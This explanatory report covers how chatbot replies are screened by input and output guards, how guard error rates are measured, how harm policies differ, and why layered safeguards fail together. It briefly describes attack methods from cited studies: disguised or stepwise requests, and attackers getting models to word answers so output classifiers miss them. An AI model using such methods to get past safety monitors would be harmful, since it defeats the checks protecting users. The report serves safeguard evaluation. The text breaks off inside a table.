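# How chatbot replies are checked for harmful suggestions, and how often the checks fail

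## Where guards sit and how their errors are counted

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one short piece (a token) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training is imperfect, so many companies add guards. A guard is any component outside the chatbot's own model that inspects a request or a reply and can stop or change what the user receives. Guards apply a policy, the written rules and categories that define harm, and policies differ between companies. The main concern is harmful suggestions, which are replies that instruct, recommend or encourage something likely to injure the user or others.

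How often a harmful suggestion reaches the user depends on several components, but most published figures describe one component tested alone. Multiplying these figures to estimate the overall rate tends to make a chatbot look safer than it is.

### The path of a message

An input guard checks each user question first and may block it, which also saves the computation of running the main model. If the question passes, the main model receives it with the rest of the conversation and either refuses or answers. The model's trained refusals are also a layer of protection, but they don't count as a guard because they happen inside the model.

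An output guard then inspects the reply. It may be a response classifier, which judges whether the reply contains content the policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Or it may be an output verifier, which checks whether the claims or advice are correct, supported by a source or permitted by a rule. A verifier might flag a wrong drug dose in a reply on a permitted topic. Some output guards wait for the whole reply, and others score it while the model is still writing.

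*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard that only flags replies, leaving the surrounding application to choose whether to cut the reply off, substitute a safe ending or send it for review. Some products screen only requests and others only replies, and a single guard can score both in one call, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

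### Why screening requests is not enough

Blocking a harmful exchange at the request takes little computation and prevents any forbidden text from being generated, but it can't catch every case, partly because an innocent request can produce a harmful reply. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an ordinary question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the reply starts explaining how to make it several paragraphs in. The main model may also be working from web pages or documents that contain planted instructions, which an input guard will miss if it checks only the user's message.

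An attack is a request or conversation that someone builds to make a chatbot give a reply its policy forbids. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes attackers who disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, or who approach the goal through small steps that each look benign. With the second method, there may be no single message that an input guard should block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own guards, found that some attacks often become detectable only once the model begins to answer.

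A guard that reads only the reply can also miss harmful content, because a line such as "here is the recipe" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the model to word its answers so that they looked innocuous to such a guard. They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that produced it.

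### Counting a guard's errors

A guard can err by letting a harmful item through or by flagging a safe one. The table shows the usual measures for two imaginary guards that judge the same 1,000 replies, 100 harmful and 900 safe.

| Measure | How to work it out | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | count, out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Safe replies flagged | count, out of 900 | 90 | 6 |
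| Recall | harmful flagged ÷ all harmful | 90% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 100% − recall | 10% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | safe flagged ÷ all safe | 10% | 0.7% |
| Precision | harmful flagged ÷ all flagged | 50% | 89% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 64% | 64% |

Researchers usually rank guards by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. By that score A and B are equal, although B lets through five times as many harmful replies as A, and A interrupts fifteen times as many safe ones as B. The miss rate is more useful for judging how often harmful replies get past a guard, but it should be read with the false-alarm rate, because a guard that flags every reply has a miss rate of zero. Precision also depends on the proportion of harmful replies in the sample, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in live traffic.

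All of these measures assume that someone has correctly judged which replies are harmful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a widely used test set called WildGuardTest. Three people labeled each of its 1,725 pairs of request and reply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.55 on whether the request was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was. The researchers settled disputes by majority vote and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed.

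Some of the errors that benchmarks count against a guard are therefore disagreements about the correct label. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy, with some errors counted under two headings. They had a reason to be generous to their own product, but they still classed two-thirds of the errors as genuine.

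### A harmful request is not a harmful reply

Published figures often don't separate harmful requests from harmful replies. Rao and colleagues labeled the two separately and added a third label for whether the model refused. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which is a routine programming task, and a model might refuse because it mistakes the question for one about violence. Neither an answer nor a refusal would do harm, but the refusal would fail the user. Someone who looks only for harmful replies would score the two the same.

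Most harmful requests to a well-trained model end in a safe reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of request and reply from seven models. At least 93% of the replies to requests labeled malicious were safe. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply to 8.5% of requests, and all seven did so for 3.5% of those requests. A guard that blocked every malicious-looking request would therefore mostly block exchanges that would have ended safely anyway. That may still be a sensible precaution, but a guard's score at detecting malicious requests is a poor measure of how many harmful replies get through.

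Judging replies also seems to be harder than judging requests. On WildGuardTest, the input guard from Lenin and colleagues' group scores an F1 of 95.9 on requests, while their output guard scores 71.9 on replies and misses 30.1% of the harmful ones. The gap does not show that one guard is better built, because the two do different tasks, but it would be misleading to take the 95.9 as a measure of protection against harmful replies. The same caution applies to Artificial Analysis's comparison. It includes WildGuardTest, which has labels for both requests and replies, but the firm scored only requests and left the space for a reply empty.

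Even a test on replies can partly measure how a guard responds to requests. Lenin and colleagues checked an early version of their output guard on 332 matched pairs, in which the same request had one safe reply and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. That pattern makes sense only if the verdict depended largely on the request, which the two replies shared. In the training data, nearly every harmful reply had been harmful from its first token, so the guard could do well without using the rest of the reply. The guard's average F1 of 72.8 on six public benchmarks for replies did not reveal this problem. The team produced a later version by training the guard further on matched pairs.

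### From single layers to the whole system

For attacks, the layers combine in a simple way:

*share of attacks that deliver harm = share the input guard passes × share of those the model answers × share of those answers the output guard misses*

The share of attacks that deliver harm is the share that the input guard passes, times the share of those that the model answers harmfully, times the share of those answers that the output guard misses. This always holds because each factor applies only to what the previous layer let through. If the input guard passes 20% of attacks, the model answers 40% of those harmfully, and the output guard misses 25% of the harmful answers, then 2% of attacks deliver harm.

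Testers seldom measure the factors this way. They usually test each layer separately, on its own set of attacks or replies. Multiplying the results can give a wrong answer, as the following invented example shows.

A tester might have 1,000 attacks, of which 800 are crude and 200 are skilfully disguised. The input guard stops every crude attack and passes every disguised one, so it passes 20%. The tester then runs the main model without guards, and it answers 100 of the 1,000 attacks, or 10%. The tester gives those 100 harmful replies to the output guard, which misses 20 of them, or 20%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.4%, so the tester expects four attacks in 1,000 to succeed.

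But suppose that 80 of the 100 attacks the model answered were disguised, including all 20 whose replies the output guard missed. In the assembled chatbot, 200 attacks reach the model, which answers 80 (40%), and the output guard misses 20 of those 80 replies (25%). Twenty attacks succeed, five times the estimate. Each component does as well as it did in its own test, but the input guard has removed the easy attacks, so the later layers face a harder mix than the one they were tested on.

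*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the condition for simple multiplication: the layers must fail independently, so that getting past one makes an attack no likelier to get past the next. For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for how far the truth departs from the product. If the layers let through shares p₁ and p₂, the share that passes both is

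p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Two layers that each let through 10% will together let through 1% if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1 they let through 10%, and the second layer adds nothing, which is the case that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns about for AI safety measures in general. A negative ρ would make the product too pessimistic. That could happen if a developer built an output guard specifically around the main model's known weaknesses.

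### Do layers fail together?

There are good reasons to expect errors to be positively correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the software researchers Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write several versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models have even more in common than those programmers did, and the paper cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable.

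*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested layered checks on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents, such as commands that destroy data. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. When one of the judges was paired with a fixed list of 174 text patterns, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors. Layers that use different methods can therefore have nearly independent errors. However, the pattern list alone missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set from outside the domain its rules covered. Yang tested actions rather than chat replies, and no attacker was adapting to the layers, so the errors may not stay nearly independent when someone is trying to defeat both.

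Alotaibi and Ahmed did use such an attacker, against seven safeguards around a small, older open model. One of the seven, a guard that checked both requests and replies, provided nearly all the protection. Alone, it cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. To see what layering contributed, the researchers removed that guard and attacked the other six together. They first estimated that 47% of harmful requests would get through, because that share had succeeded against every one of the six when tested singly, but 57% got through the combined system.

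That estimate took into account which requests got past which safeguards, which a plain product does not, but it was still too low. The safeguards run in sequence and some change what the next one sees, so the assembled system differed somewhat from the parts the researchers had tested. Much of the overlap between safeguards arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Allowing for that removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards, but only 34% on a second model with stronger refusal training.

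Adding layers increases false alarms, because any one layer can block a harmless request. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. When combined, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused on its own.

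## How harmful suggestions are defined and sorted

A guard's error rate depends on the policy that defines what counts as harmful, so two guards with the same miss rate may miss different kinds of harmful replies. Developers have not settled on a common policy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, reports that many organizations still write their own category lists, although several leading laboratories use one from the industry consortium MLCommons as a reference.

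### Five category lists

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the harms on the list MLCommons wrote for AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how they answer dangerous requests. Ghosh also led the work on NVIDIA's list, which *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used to label conversations for training guards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the policy behind a family of open guards. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the definitions from 17 lists, including those behind OpenAI's moderation tool and KORA, a benchmark that more than 30 child-safety experts developed for chatbots used by children.

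| List | Categories | Place for bad medical, legal or financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, specialized advice, sexual content | Yes, but the test is whether the reply has a disclaimer |
| OpenAI moderation | 13: two each for harassment, hate, illicit acts, sexual content and violence, and three for self-harm | No |
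| NVIDIA Aegis 2.0 | 23: 12 core categories such as violence, threats and controlled substances; nine finer ones such as malware, manipulation and "Unauthorized Advice"; "Other"; "Needs Caution" | Yes, by name |
| Qwen3Guard | 9: violence, nonviolent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright, and (for requests only) attempts to override the model's instructions | No |
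| KORA | 26, including self-harm and eating disorders, mental health mishandling, emotional attachment to the chatbot, and misinformation | In part: false information, and acting as a therapist |

The last column matters because a user can come to harm through bad advice without attacking anything. Under AILuminate, a reply may give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice as long as it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to judge whether the advice is accurate. A reply with the wrong drug dose can therefore pass if it adds "ask your doctor", while a reply with the right dose fails if it has no disclaimer. The rule is easy to apply because annotators can spot a disclaimer without medical training. MLCommons lets developers leave out the whole category if it does not suit their product.

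Meta's Llama Guard models also have a category called "Specialized Advice", but the definition that Egal and Taskin recorded covers any reply containing specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Taken literally, it would count both doses as violations, even with a disclaimer.

NVIDIA's "Unauthorized Advice" category came from annotators' notes. When a conversation seemed unsafe but fit none of the 12 core categories, annotators chose "Other" and described the problem in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted those descriptions into the nine finer categories. The guard's instructions name this category but don't include a rule for applying it. The NVIDIA team wrote rules for financial, legal and medical advice in a separate experiment on adding new policies. The medical rules permit general information but forbid personal diagnosis, false claims about treatments and encouragement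 to put off seeing a doctor.

The OpenAI and Qwen lists have no category for wrong advice. It counts as a violation only if it falls under another category, so a guard could score perfectly against either list and still let through a reply that recommends the wrong antibiotic or misstates a court deadline. An output verifier is meant to catch those errors.

### Instruction, detail and encouragement

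Most categories name a topic, but the topic alone doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. A nurse may need to know at what dose a drug becomes dangerous, and a historian may ask about chemical attacks in the First World War. Lenin and colleagues distinguish harmful from harmless answers on the same topic by how specific the answer is, how easily someone could act on it, and the direction of its intent, for example whether it helps a reader prevent a crime or commit one.

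AILuminate similarly allows replies to describe violent crime, weapons and self-harm, but not to enable, encourage or endorse them. A reply that encourages violence fails even if it doesn't enable it. For example, telling an angry user that his neighbor deserves a beating encourages violence without giving instructions.

Whether a reply enables harm depends on how much usable detail it adds. Ghosh and colleagues let a chatbot repeat common knowledge because a search engine would supply it too, but only if the information is too general to act on and the user has shown no malicious intent. A reply goes beyond common knowledge if it reveals obscure or secret information, or if it assembles available facts into a plan. A plan can enable harm even if every fact in it is already online, because the user no longer has to find the facts and work out how they fit together. Similarly, NVIDIA's rules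 for drugs allow a reply to explain in general how people manufacture a substance, but not to give the steps.

The rule against encouraging harm also has exceptions. In AILuminate, a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, although the chatbot may not urge the user to. A reply may also endorse smoking or extreme sports, because people who do them are not trying to get hurt. The fiction exception is harder to apply because attackers also use stories to disguise requests for instructions. The Ghosh guidance allows a character to encourage harmful acts, which is a narrower permission than allowing a character to give working instructions.

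### Who is asking

The same reply can be acceptable for one user and harmful for another. AILuminate's annotators assume good intentions when a case is ambiguous, but the exception for common knowledge does not apply if the user has shown malicious intent. NVIDIA's rules on self-harm are stricter: if a user expresses or implies a wish to self-harm, any information or advice other than suitable health resources is a violation.

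A guard usually knows little about the user beyond the conversation, and a user can falsely claim to be a nurse. Most categories also don't describe the user's situation. Egal and Taskin could classify 144 of the 174 categories in their 17 lists. Of these, 104 describe the chatbot's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. None of the 144 covers a user who reveals that another person is hurting them.

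Egal and Taskin give the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry. A reply that helps with the homework and ignores the rest contains nothing forbidden, so a guard built on any of these lists has no category for the failure. Egal and Taskin wrote five fictional disclosures and sent each to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized the harm when the child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. Five test messages are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the lists lack a category for this failure whatever the rate is. Adding one would not be enough, because guards respond to a flag by blocking or refusing, and cutting off a child who has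 just disclosed abuse could make matters worse.

### Why the label belongs to the reply

Ghosh and colleagues tell AILuminate's annotators to judge the reply and use the request only as context. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, someone asks for arson techniques and the chatbot explains how investigators study fires, so the request is harmful but the reply is safe. Their pesticide example is the reverse, with a harmless request and a harmful reply.

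Of the 478,532 replies in their first training set, 264,059 answered requests from the harmful part of their policy, but only 144,721 replies in the whole set were unsafe. Copying each request's label to its reply would therefore have mislabeled at least 119,000 safe replies, about a quarter of the set.

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA had annotators label each conversation as a whole, so a polite refusal could be labeled "unsafe" because of the question before it. A guard trained on those labels had an F1 of 51 on the replies in WildGuardTest, which the researchers describe as no better than chance. Guards scored about 76 or 77 when trained on separate labels for the replies, assigned by a vote of three language models.

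A single reply can also contain both a refusal and an answer. Lenin and colleagues found that 7% of the replies in their first training set partly refused and partly complied. They label a reply unsafe if it contains a refusal but then gives the procedure, because the user still gets the instructions. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a method for judging the same content under different policies, reports that most working safety standards also treat a disclaimer followed by instructions as unsafe. Whether a disclaimer makes a reply acceptable depends on the category. Under AILuminate, it can do so for medical advice but not for instructions for making a weapon.

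### Grades between safe and unsafe

Some developers add a middle grade for cases that a yes-or-no label handles badly. NVIDIA introduced "Needs Caution" in *AEGIS* (2024), the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, to avoid labeling ambiguous content unsafe and so blocking the user. Each developer can decide how to treat the grade. For example, a gaming company might allow dark humor that a company selling to businesses would block. In Aegis 2.0, "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people labeled, or 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted these items as safe in all their published experiments.

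The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines Qwen3Guard's middle grade, "controversial", as content whose harmfulness depends on context or that people may disagree about. The Qwen Team had few examples of it, so they used models to find more. They split their training data in half and trained two models on one half, adjusting the mix of safe and unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other lenient. Both models then labeled the other half, and the team marked the items on which they disagreed as controversial. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. In practice, the grade marks content close to a model's own line between safe and unsafe, which probably overlaps with what people dispute but need not match it.

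A guard's score can change a great deal depending on whether its middle grade counts as safe or unsafe. When the smallest Qwen3Guard model classifies requests and "controversial" counts as unsafe, its F1 is 90.8 on NVIDIA's original Aegis test and 66.5 on OpenAI's moderation test. When "controversial" counts as safe, the scores are 76.9 and 77.6. These opposite shifts suggest that NVIDIA labeled borderline requests more strictly than OpenAI did. The Qwen Team's published averages use whichever setting did better on each test, which a company choosing one setting for its chatbot can't do.

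The same switch changes that model's F1 by at most 2.4 points on any of seven English tests of replies. This may be because developers disagree less about harmful answers than about suspicious questions, or because the model grades few replies as controversial.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) explains that OpenAI's tool returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category and a yes-or-no flag, and that OpenAI does not reveal the threshold that turns scores into flags. The tool has no named middle grade, but developers can use the scores to set their own borderline range.

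### A policy with 2,940 subcategories

Defining each category in a few sentences leaves many cases open. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input guard from the company Astroware AI that uses a more detailed set of written rules, which the company calls a constitution. The constitution has 46 policies, 29 for kinds of harm and 17 for ordinary harmless subjects such as programming and daily life. These divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guards typically had between 9 and 14 categories in all. Lenin and colleagues later used the constitution unchanged for their output guard.

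Each harmful subcategory comes with lists of the words it shares with innocent text and the innocent uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the word "accelerant" could come from someone planning a fire or from a forensic report. The violence policy also has a section for figures of speech such as "crush the competition". The company used these entries to generate pairs of training requests that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Of the 1.26 million training requests, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory.

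The constitution also sorts subjects into four risk tiers, which determine how much room each leaves for harmless discussion:

- *Critical* subjects, such as chemical weapons and child sexual abuse material, leave very little.
- *High* covers violence, weapons and hacking, where some legitimate discussion is possible.
- *Moderate* covers drugs and fraud, which have many legitimate uses.
- *Sensitive* covers self-harm and hate speech, where the verdict depends heavily on context and false alarms are likely.

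These tiers describe a subject, whereas "controversial" describes a particular message. The guard chooses among 75 labels, which are then reduced to safe or unsafe. It does not report the tiers.

The detail mainly helps developers, who can see which subcategory a mistake belongs to and generate more examples for it. It also creates more boundaries to keep consistent, a risk that *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges. Writing a rule down does not guarantee that a guard learns it. NVIDIA's team trained one guard with detailed rules for each core category in its instructions and another with only the names of all 23 categories. Averaged over four tests, the first scored an F1 of 79.3 and the second 80.3. After the team added examples of refusals to the training data, the difference shrank to less than half a point. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model already knew what the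 categories meant. If so, the labeled examples probably affect what a guard flags more than the written rules do, and HaloGuard's method of turning rules into examples is sensible.

### One diet plan under three policies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she was treated for anorexia, and later asks how to lose weight quickly before a wedding. The chatbot gives her a one-week meal plan with far less food than an adult needs, praises her discipline, and suggests that she check with a doctor before starting.

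**AILuminate**'s self-harm definition lists disordered eating among the acts that a reply may not enable or encourage, so an annotator has good grounds to fail this reply. But the definition also permits encouraging risky activities when self-harm is not the aim, and the user says her aim is to look good at a wedding. The plan passes as health advice because it has a disclaimer. A reply fails overall if it violates any category, so the verdict depends on the self-harm definition. "Harmful" is the better reading because the definition explicitly mentions disordered eating, though two careful annotators could disagree. Version 1.0 of the benchmark tests only single requests and replies, so it would not include a case where the user had mentioned her illness several messages earlier.

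The self-harm rules in **NVIDIA Aegis 2.0** do not name eating disorders, so the annotator would have to decide whether her history and her request together imply a wish to self-harm. If so, the rules forbid all diet advice. If not, the annotator might choose "Unauthorized Advice", which has no rule attached in the guard's instructions, or "Needs Caution", which counts as safe in the published experiments. The plan might count as personal advice under the experimental rules on medical advice, but only if a developer had added them.

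HaloGuard has a policy for eating disorders, separate from the one for suicide and self-harm. It forbids content such as harmful weight-loss tactics and allows content such as recovery and nutrition education. Of the three, HaloGuard most clearly classifies the plan as harmful, and the suggestion to see a doctor does not change that.

If the user had never mentioned anorexia, the same reply would less clearly violate any of the three policies. Only a guard that processes the earlier conversation as well as the reply, as an exchange classifier does, could distinguish the two cases.

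### How much the labels disagree

Differences between category lists make datasets hard to combine. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine datasets. Some used different names for similar violations, and others had only safe and unsafe labels. The researchers reduced the combined list to 19 categories and then to 15. Translating the old labels directly would have introduced errors, so they relabeled everything. They accepted a label when three language models agreed both on whether an item was unsafe and on which categories it violated. This settled 20,133 items, and human experts judged the rest.

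Some labels conflict because annotators were judging different things. *CourtGuard* examined cases in which applying a different policy to BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels, changed a label. Most of the changes had one of two causes. Labels in BeaverTails rate the answer in light of the question, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can be labeled safe, and the dataset's categories did not match those of the other policy. Neither cause implies that an annotator made a mistake.

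People also disagree when they work from the same policy. BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether an item was safe 81.68% of the time, and NVIDIA's 12 annotators agreed about 74% of the time. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they can't be compared directly with the WildGuardTest score of 0.50 for replies, which corrects for it. If half the items were harmful and annotators guessed at random, they would agree half the time. On that assumption, 81.68% corresponds to about 0.63 on the WildGuardTest scale.

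Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, had three language models sort unsafe requests into 28 subcategories. The models' agreement on the subcategory was 0.70 for text, on a similar scale. Models that share training data can share mistakes, so this does not show that they apply the categories better than people would. The researchers also checked 300 items, across text and images, against human judgment and found more than 90% agreement with the models' majority vote.

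To explain such disagreements, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled the rules that each annotator seemed to follow. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and judged the whole exchange instead of only the reply. Others thought that changing the subject was an inadequate response to a dangerous request, or that asking a follow-up question was harmful in itself. The reference labels marked all these replies as safe, but the written policy did not clearly cover deflections or follow-up questions. Clearer instructions can correct the misunderstanding, but whoever owns the policy has to decide how it should treat deflections and follow-up questions.

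## Classifiers that judge a finished reply

Most response classifiers are language models themselves. A developer takes a general model, usually a small one, and trains it further on labeled conversations until it returns a safety verdict instead of a chat reply. Nearly all the classifiers in this section score a reply only after it is finished. HaloGuard 2.0 scores a reply token by token while the chatbot writes it, but its developers compare it with the others on the same tests.

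### From a reply to a verdict

Meta's first Llama Guard set the pattern for most later guards. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the format for the answer (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells the user to steal one from a zoo. The guard should answer "safe" if instructed to judge the user, but "unsafe", followed by the number of the criminal planning category, if instructed to judge the chatbot.

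At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Only two of those probabilities matter for the verdict:

*score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))*

The guard flags the reply if the score reaches the threshold. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other words. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the reply, because "unsafe" only has to be at least as likely as "safe". With a threshold of 0.8, the reply passes, because "unsafe" would have to be at least four times as likely as "safe" and is only three times as likely.

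*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the words "yes" and "no", with a threshold of 0.5. Its guard is built on a small model from the French company Mistral. Inan and colleagues take the score directly from the probability of the first token. The two methods give nearly the same result when the model assigns almost no probability to other words.

If the verdict is "unsafe", Llama Guard lists the violated categories on a second line. Because the model writes the verdict first, the categories can't influence it. Developers can get a separate score for each category by asking about one at a time, but this takes one run per category. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran Shieldstral ten times on every social media post, once for each kind of harm in the policy.

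Meta's in-house testers labeled 13,997 pairs of request and reply for Llama Guard, and the team trained it on three-quarters of them. A guard could learn those labels without using the written policy, so Inan and colleagues altered some of the examples. They deleted from the policy every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". To label these examples correctly, the guard has to check the text against the policy it was given.

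On replies from the remaining quarter, Llama Guard scored 0.953 on a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.769, but the test followed Meta's policy, which only Llama Guard had been trained to apply. Later versions of Llama Guard do much worse on tests that follow other policies.

### A separate label for refusals

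WildGuard, released in 2024 with the test set WildGuardTest, classifies in one call whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Artificial Analysis reproduces the standard instructions for these three judgments. Checking for refusals helps because a refusal and a dangerous answer to the same request can both use much of its vocabulary.

A refusal label can also change the verdict. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that counts any reply the guard labels a refusal as safe. This would prevent false alarms on polite refusals of alarming requests. It would also let a harmful reply through if the chatbot declined, gave the procedure anyway, and the guard labeled the whole reply a refusal. For their published scores, the researchers used a different rule, which combines the safety verdict with the guard's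 harm categories.

GLiGuard also differs from Llama Guard in that it scores labels instead of writing an answer. It takes the text and the names of all the labels as input, then scores every label in a single pass. It has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), while the guards that Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. It processed up to 16 times as much text per second as those guards and had the second-highest average F1 on replies. Sorting replies into known categories may therefore not need a large model.

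### Policies supplied at run time

A classifier with a fixed policy judges a passage about hacking the same way in every product, although the passage may be routine in a security tool and out of place in a mental health app. Llama Guard 4 applies Meta's policy automatically, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to override the model's normal input to test it with a different policy.

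The first Llama Guard could already use another company's categories, with modest gains. On OpenAI's moderation test, which contains only requests, its score rose from 0.837 with Meta's categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872. The examples helped more than the category descriptions did, which fits NVIDIA's finding that detailed rules barely changed what its guard flagged.

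Developers have since built guards, including Shieldstral, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, specifically to follow a policy supplied at run time. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote a short policy that distinguishes requests for harm from harmless mentions of a sensitive topic, lists nine kinds of violation, and gives six example messages with the correct verdicts.

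Shieldstral takes an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the text promotes violence, and the text itself. Calvi and colleagues trained it on about 54 million examples, many of which pair one text with two questions. For example, a message urging someone to burn down a house gets "yes" for a question about encouraging violence and "no" for a question about some other harm. A classifier that only recognized harmful text in general would wrongly answer "yes" to the second question.

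The researchers tested this skill on 52 kinds of harm whose names and boundaries differed from those in training. For each question, the test has texts that match it and texts that are harmful in a different way. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1. The skill seems to depend heavily on the paired examples. On a similar set used during development, a version of Shieldstral trained only on public safety datasets caught 46% of the matching texts. Adding paired examples written by a language model raised this to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. The final version, which blends several trained models, regained the lost precision but caught 86% of the matching texts.

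The team generated the test texts in much the same way as the training pairs, but with different language models. Real policies contain exceptions and vague wording that such a test may not capture, so a company would probably get lower scores with its own rules.

### Guards that reason first

Some guards write out an analysis before they give a verdict. GuardReasoner, a family of open guards from 2025, does this, as does gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about the policy it is given. In principle, the analysis gives the guard more computation for hard cases and leaves a record for a human reviewer.

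Reasoning before giving a verdict makes a classifier slower. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the largest GuardReasoner wrote an average of 269 tokens of reasoning and took 792 milliseconds per exchange. A Qwen3Guard model of the same size, which gives its verdict directly, took 64 milliseconds. On replies, GuardReasoner had an F1 score of 81.0 and Qwen3Guard 81.3. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found Qwen3Guard slightly ahead on text replies, by 78.8 to 77.3. Their new reasoning guards, which also handle images, video and sound, scored about 75.

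Those guards differ in their training data as well as in whether they reason. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues further trained GuardReasoner models of three sizes, either on verdicts alone or on written reasoning followed by verdicts. When judging replies, the two smaller models scored 0.9 and 0.7 F1 points higher after training on verdicts alone, while the largest scored 1.0 point higher after training with written reasoning. These small differences are little evidence that reasoning improves verdicts on replies. However, all three models had already learned to reason, so the versions trained on verdicts alone may have kept some of the benefit.

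Reasoning may help more when the policy is unfamiliar. Calvi and colleagues partly credit it for gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over Shieldstral on their test of new categories. But gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion parameters and Shieldstral has 3 billion, so the size difference could also explain the result.

The written analysis also doesn't always match the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that give a verdict of "safe" after their reasoning identifies a danger, and guards that give a verdict of "unsafe" when their reasoning contains no grounds for it. Training that tied the verdict more closely to the reasoning raised the average F1 of the paper's larger guard on replies from 80.8 to 81.7.

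Liu and colleagues' guard, REALGUARD, feeds its internal state back into itself, usually a few times, and then gives a verdict without writing an analysis. A second model writes an explanation only if a reviewer asks for one. This design reduced the time per verdict to 57 milliseconds for the largest version, which had an F1 of 81.6 on replies.

The explanations can sound convincing even when the verdict is wrong. In one case, a user asked whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal, and the chatbot said it isn't, although an overdose can kill. REALGUARD classified the reply as harmless, and the explanation described it as factual information. Neither model looked anything up. An output verifier is meant to catch that kind of error.

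### Six tests of replies

Lenin and colleagues scored HaloGuard 2.0 on six English benchmarks that label replies, with 12,347 replies in all.

| Benchmark | Replies | Harmful | What it contains |
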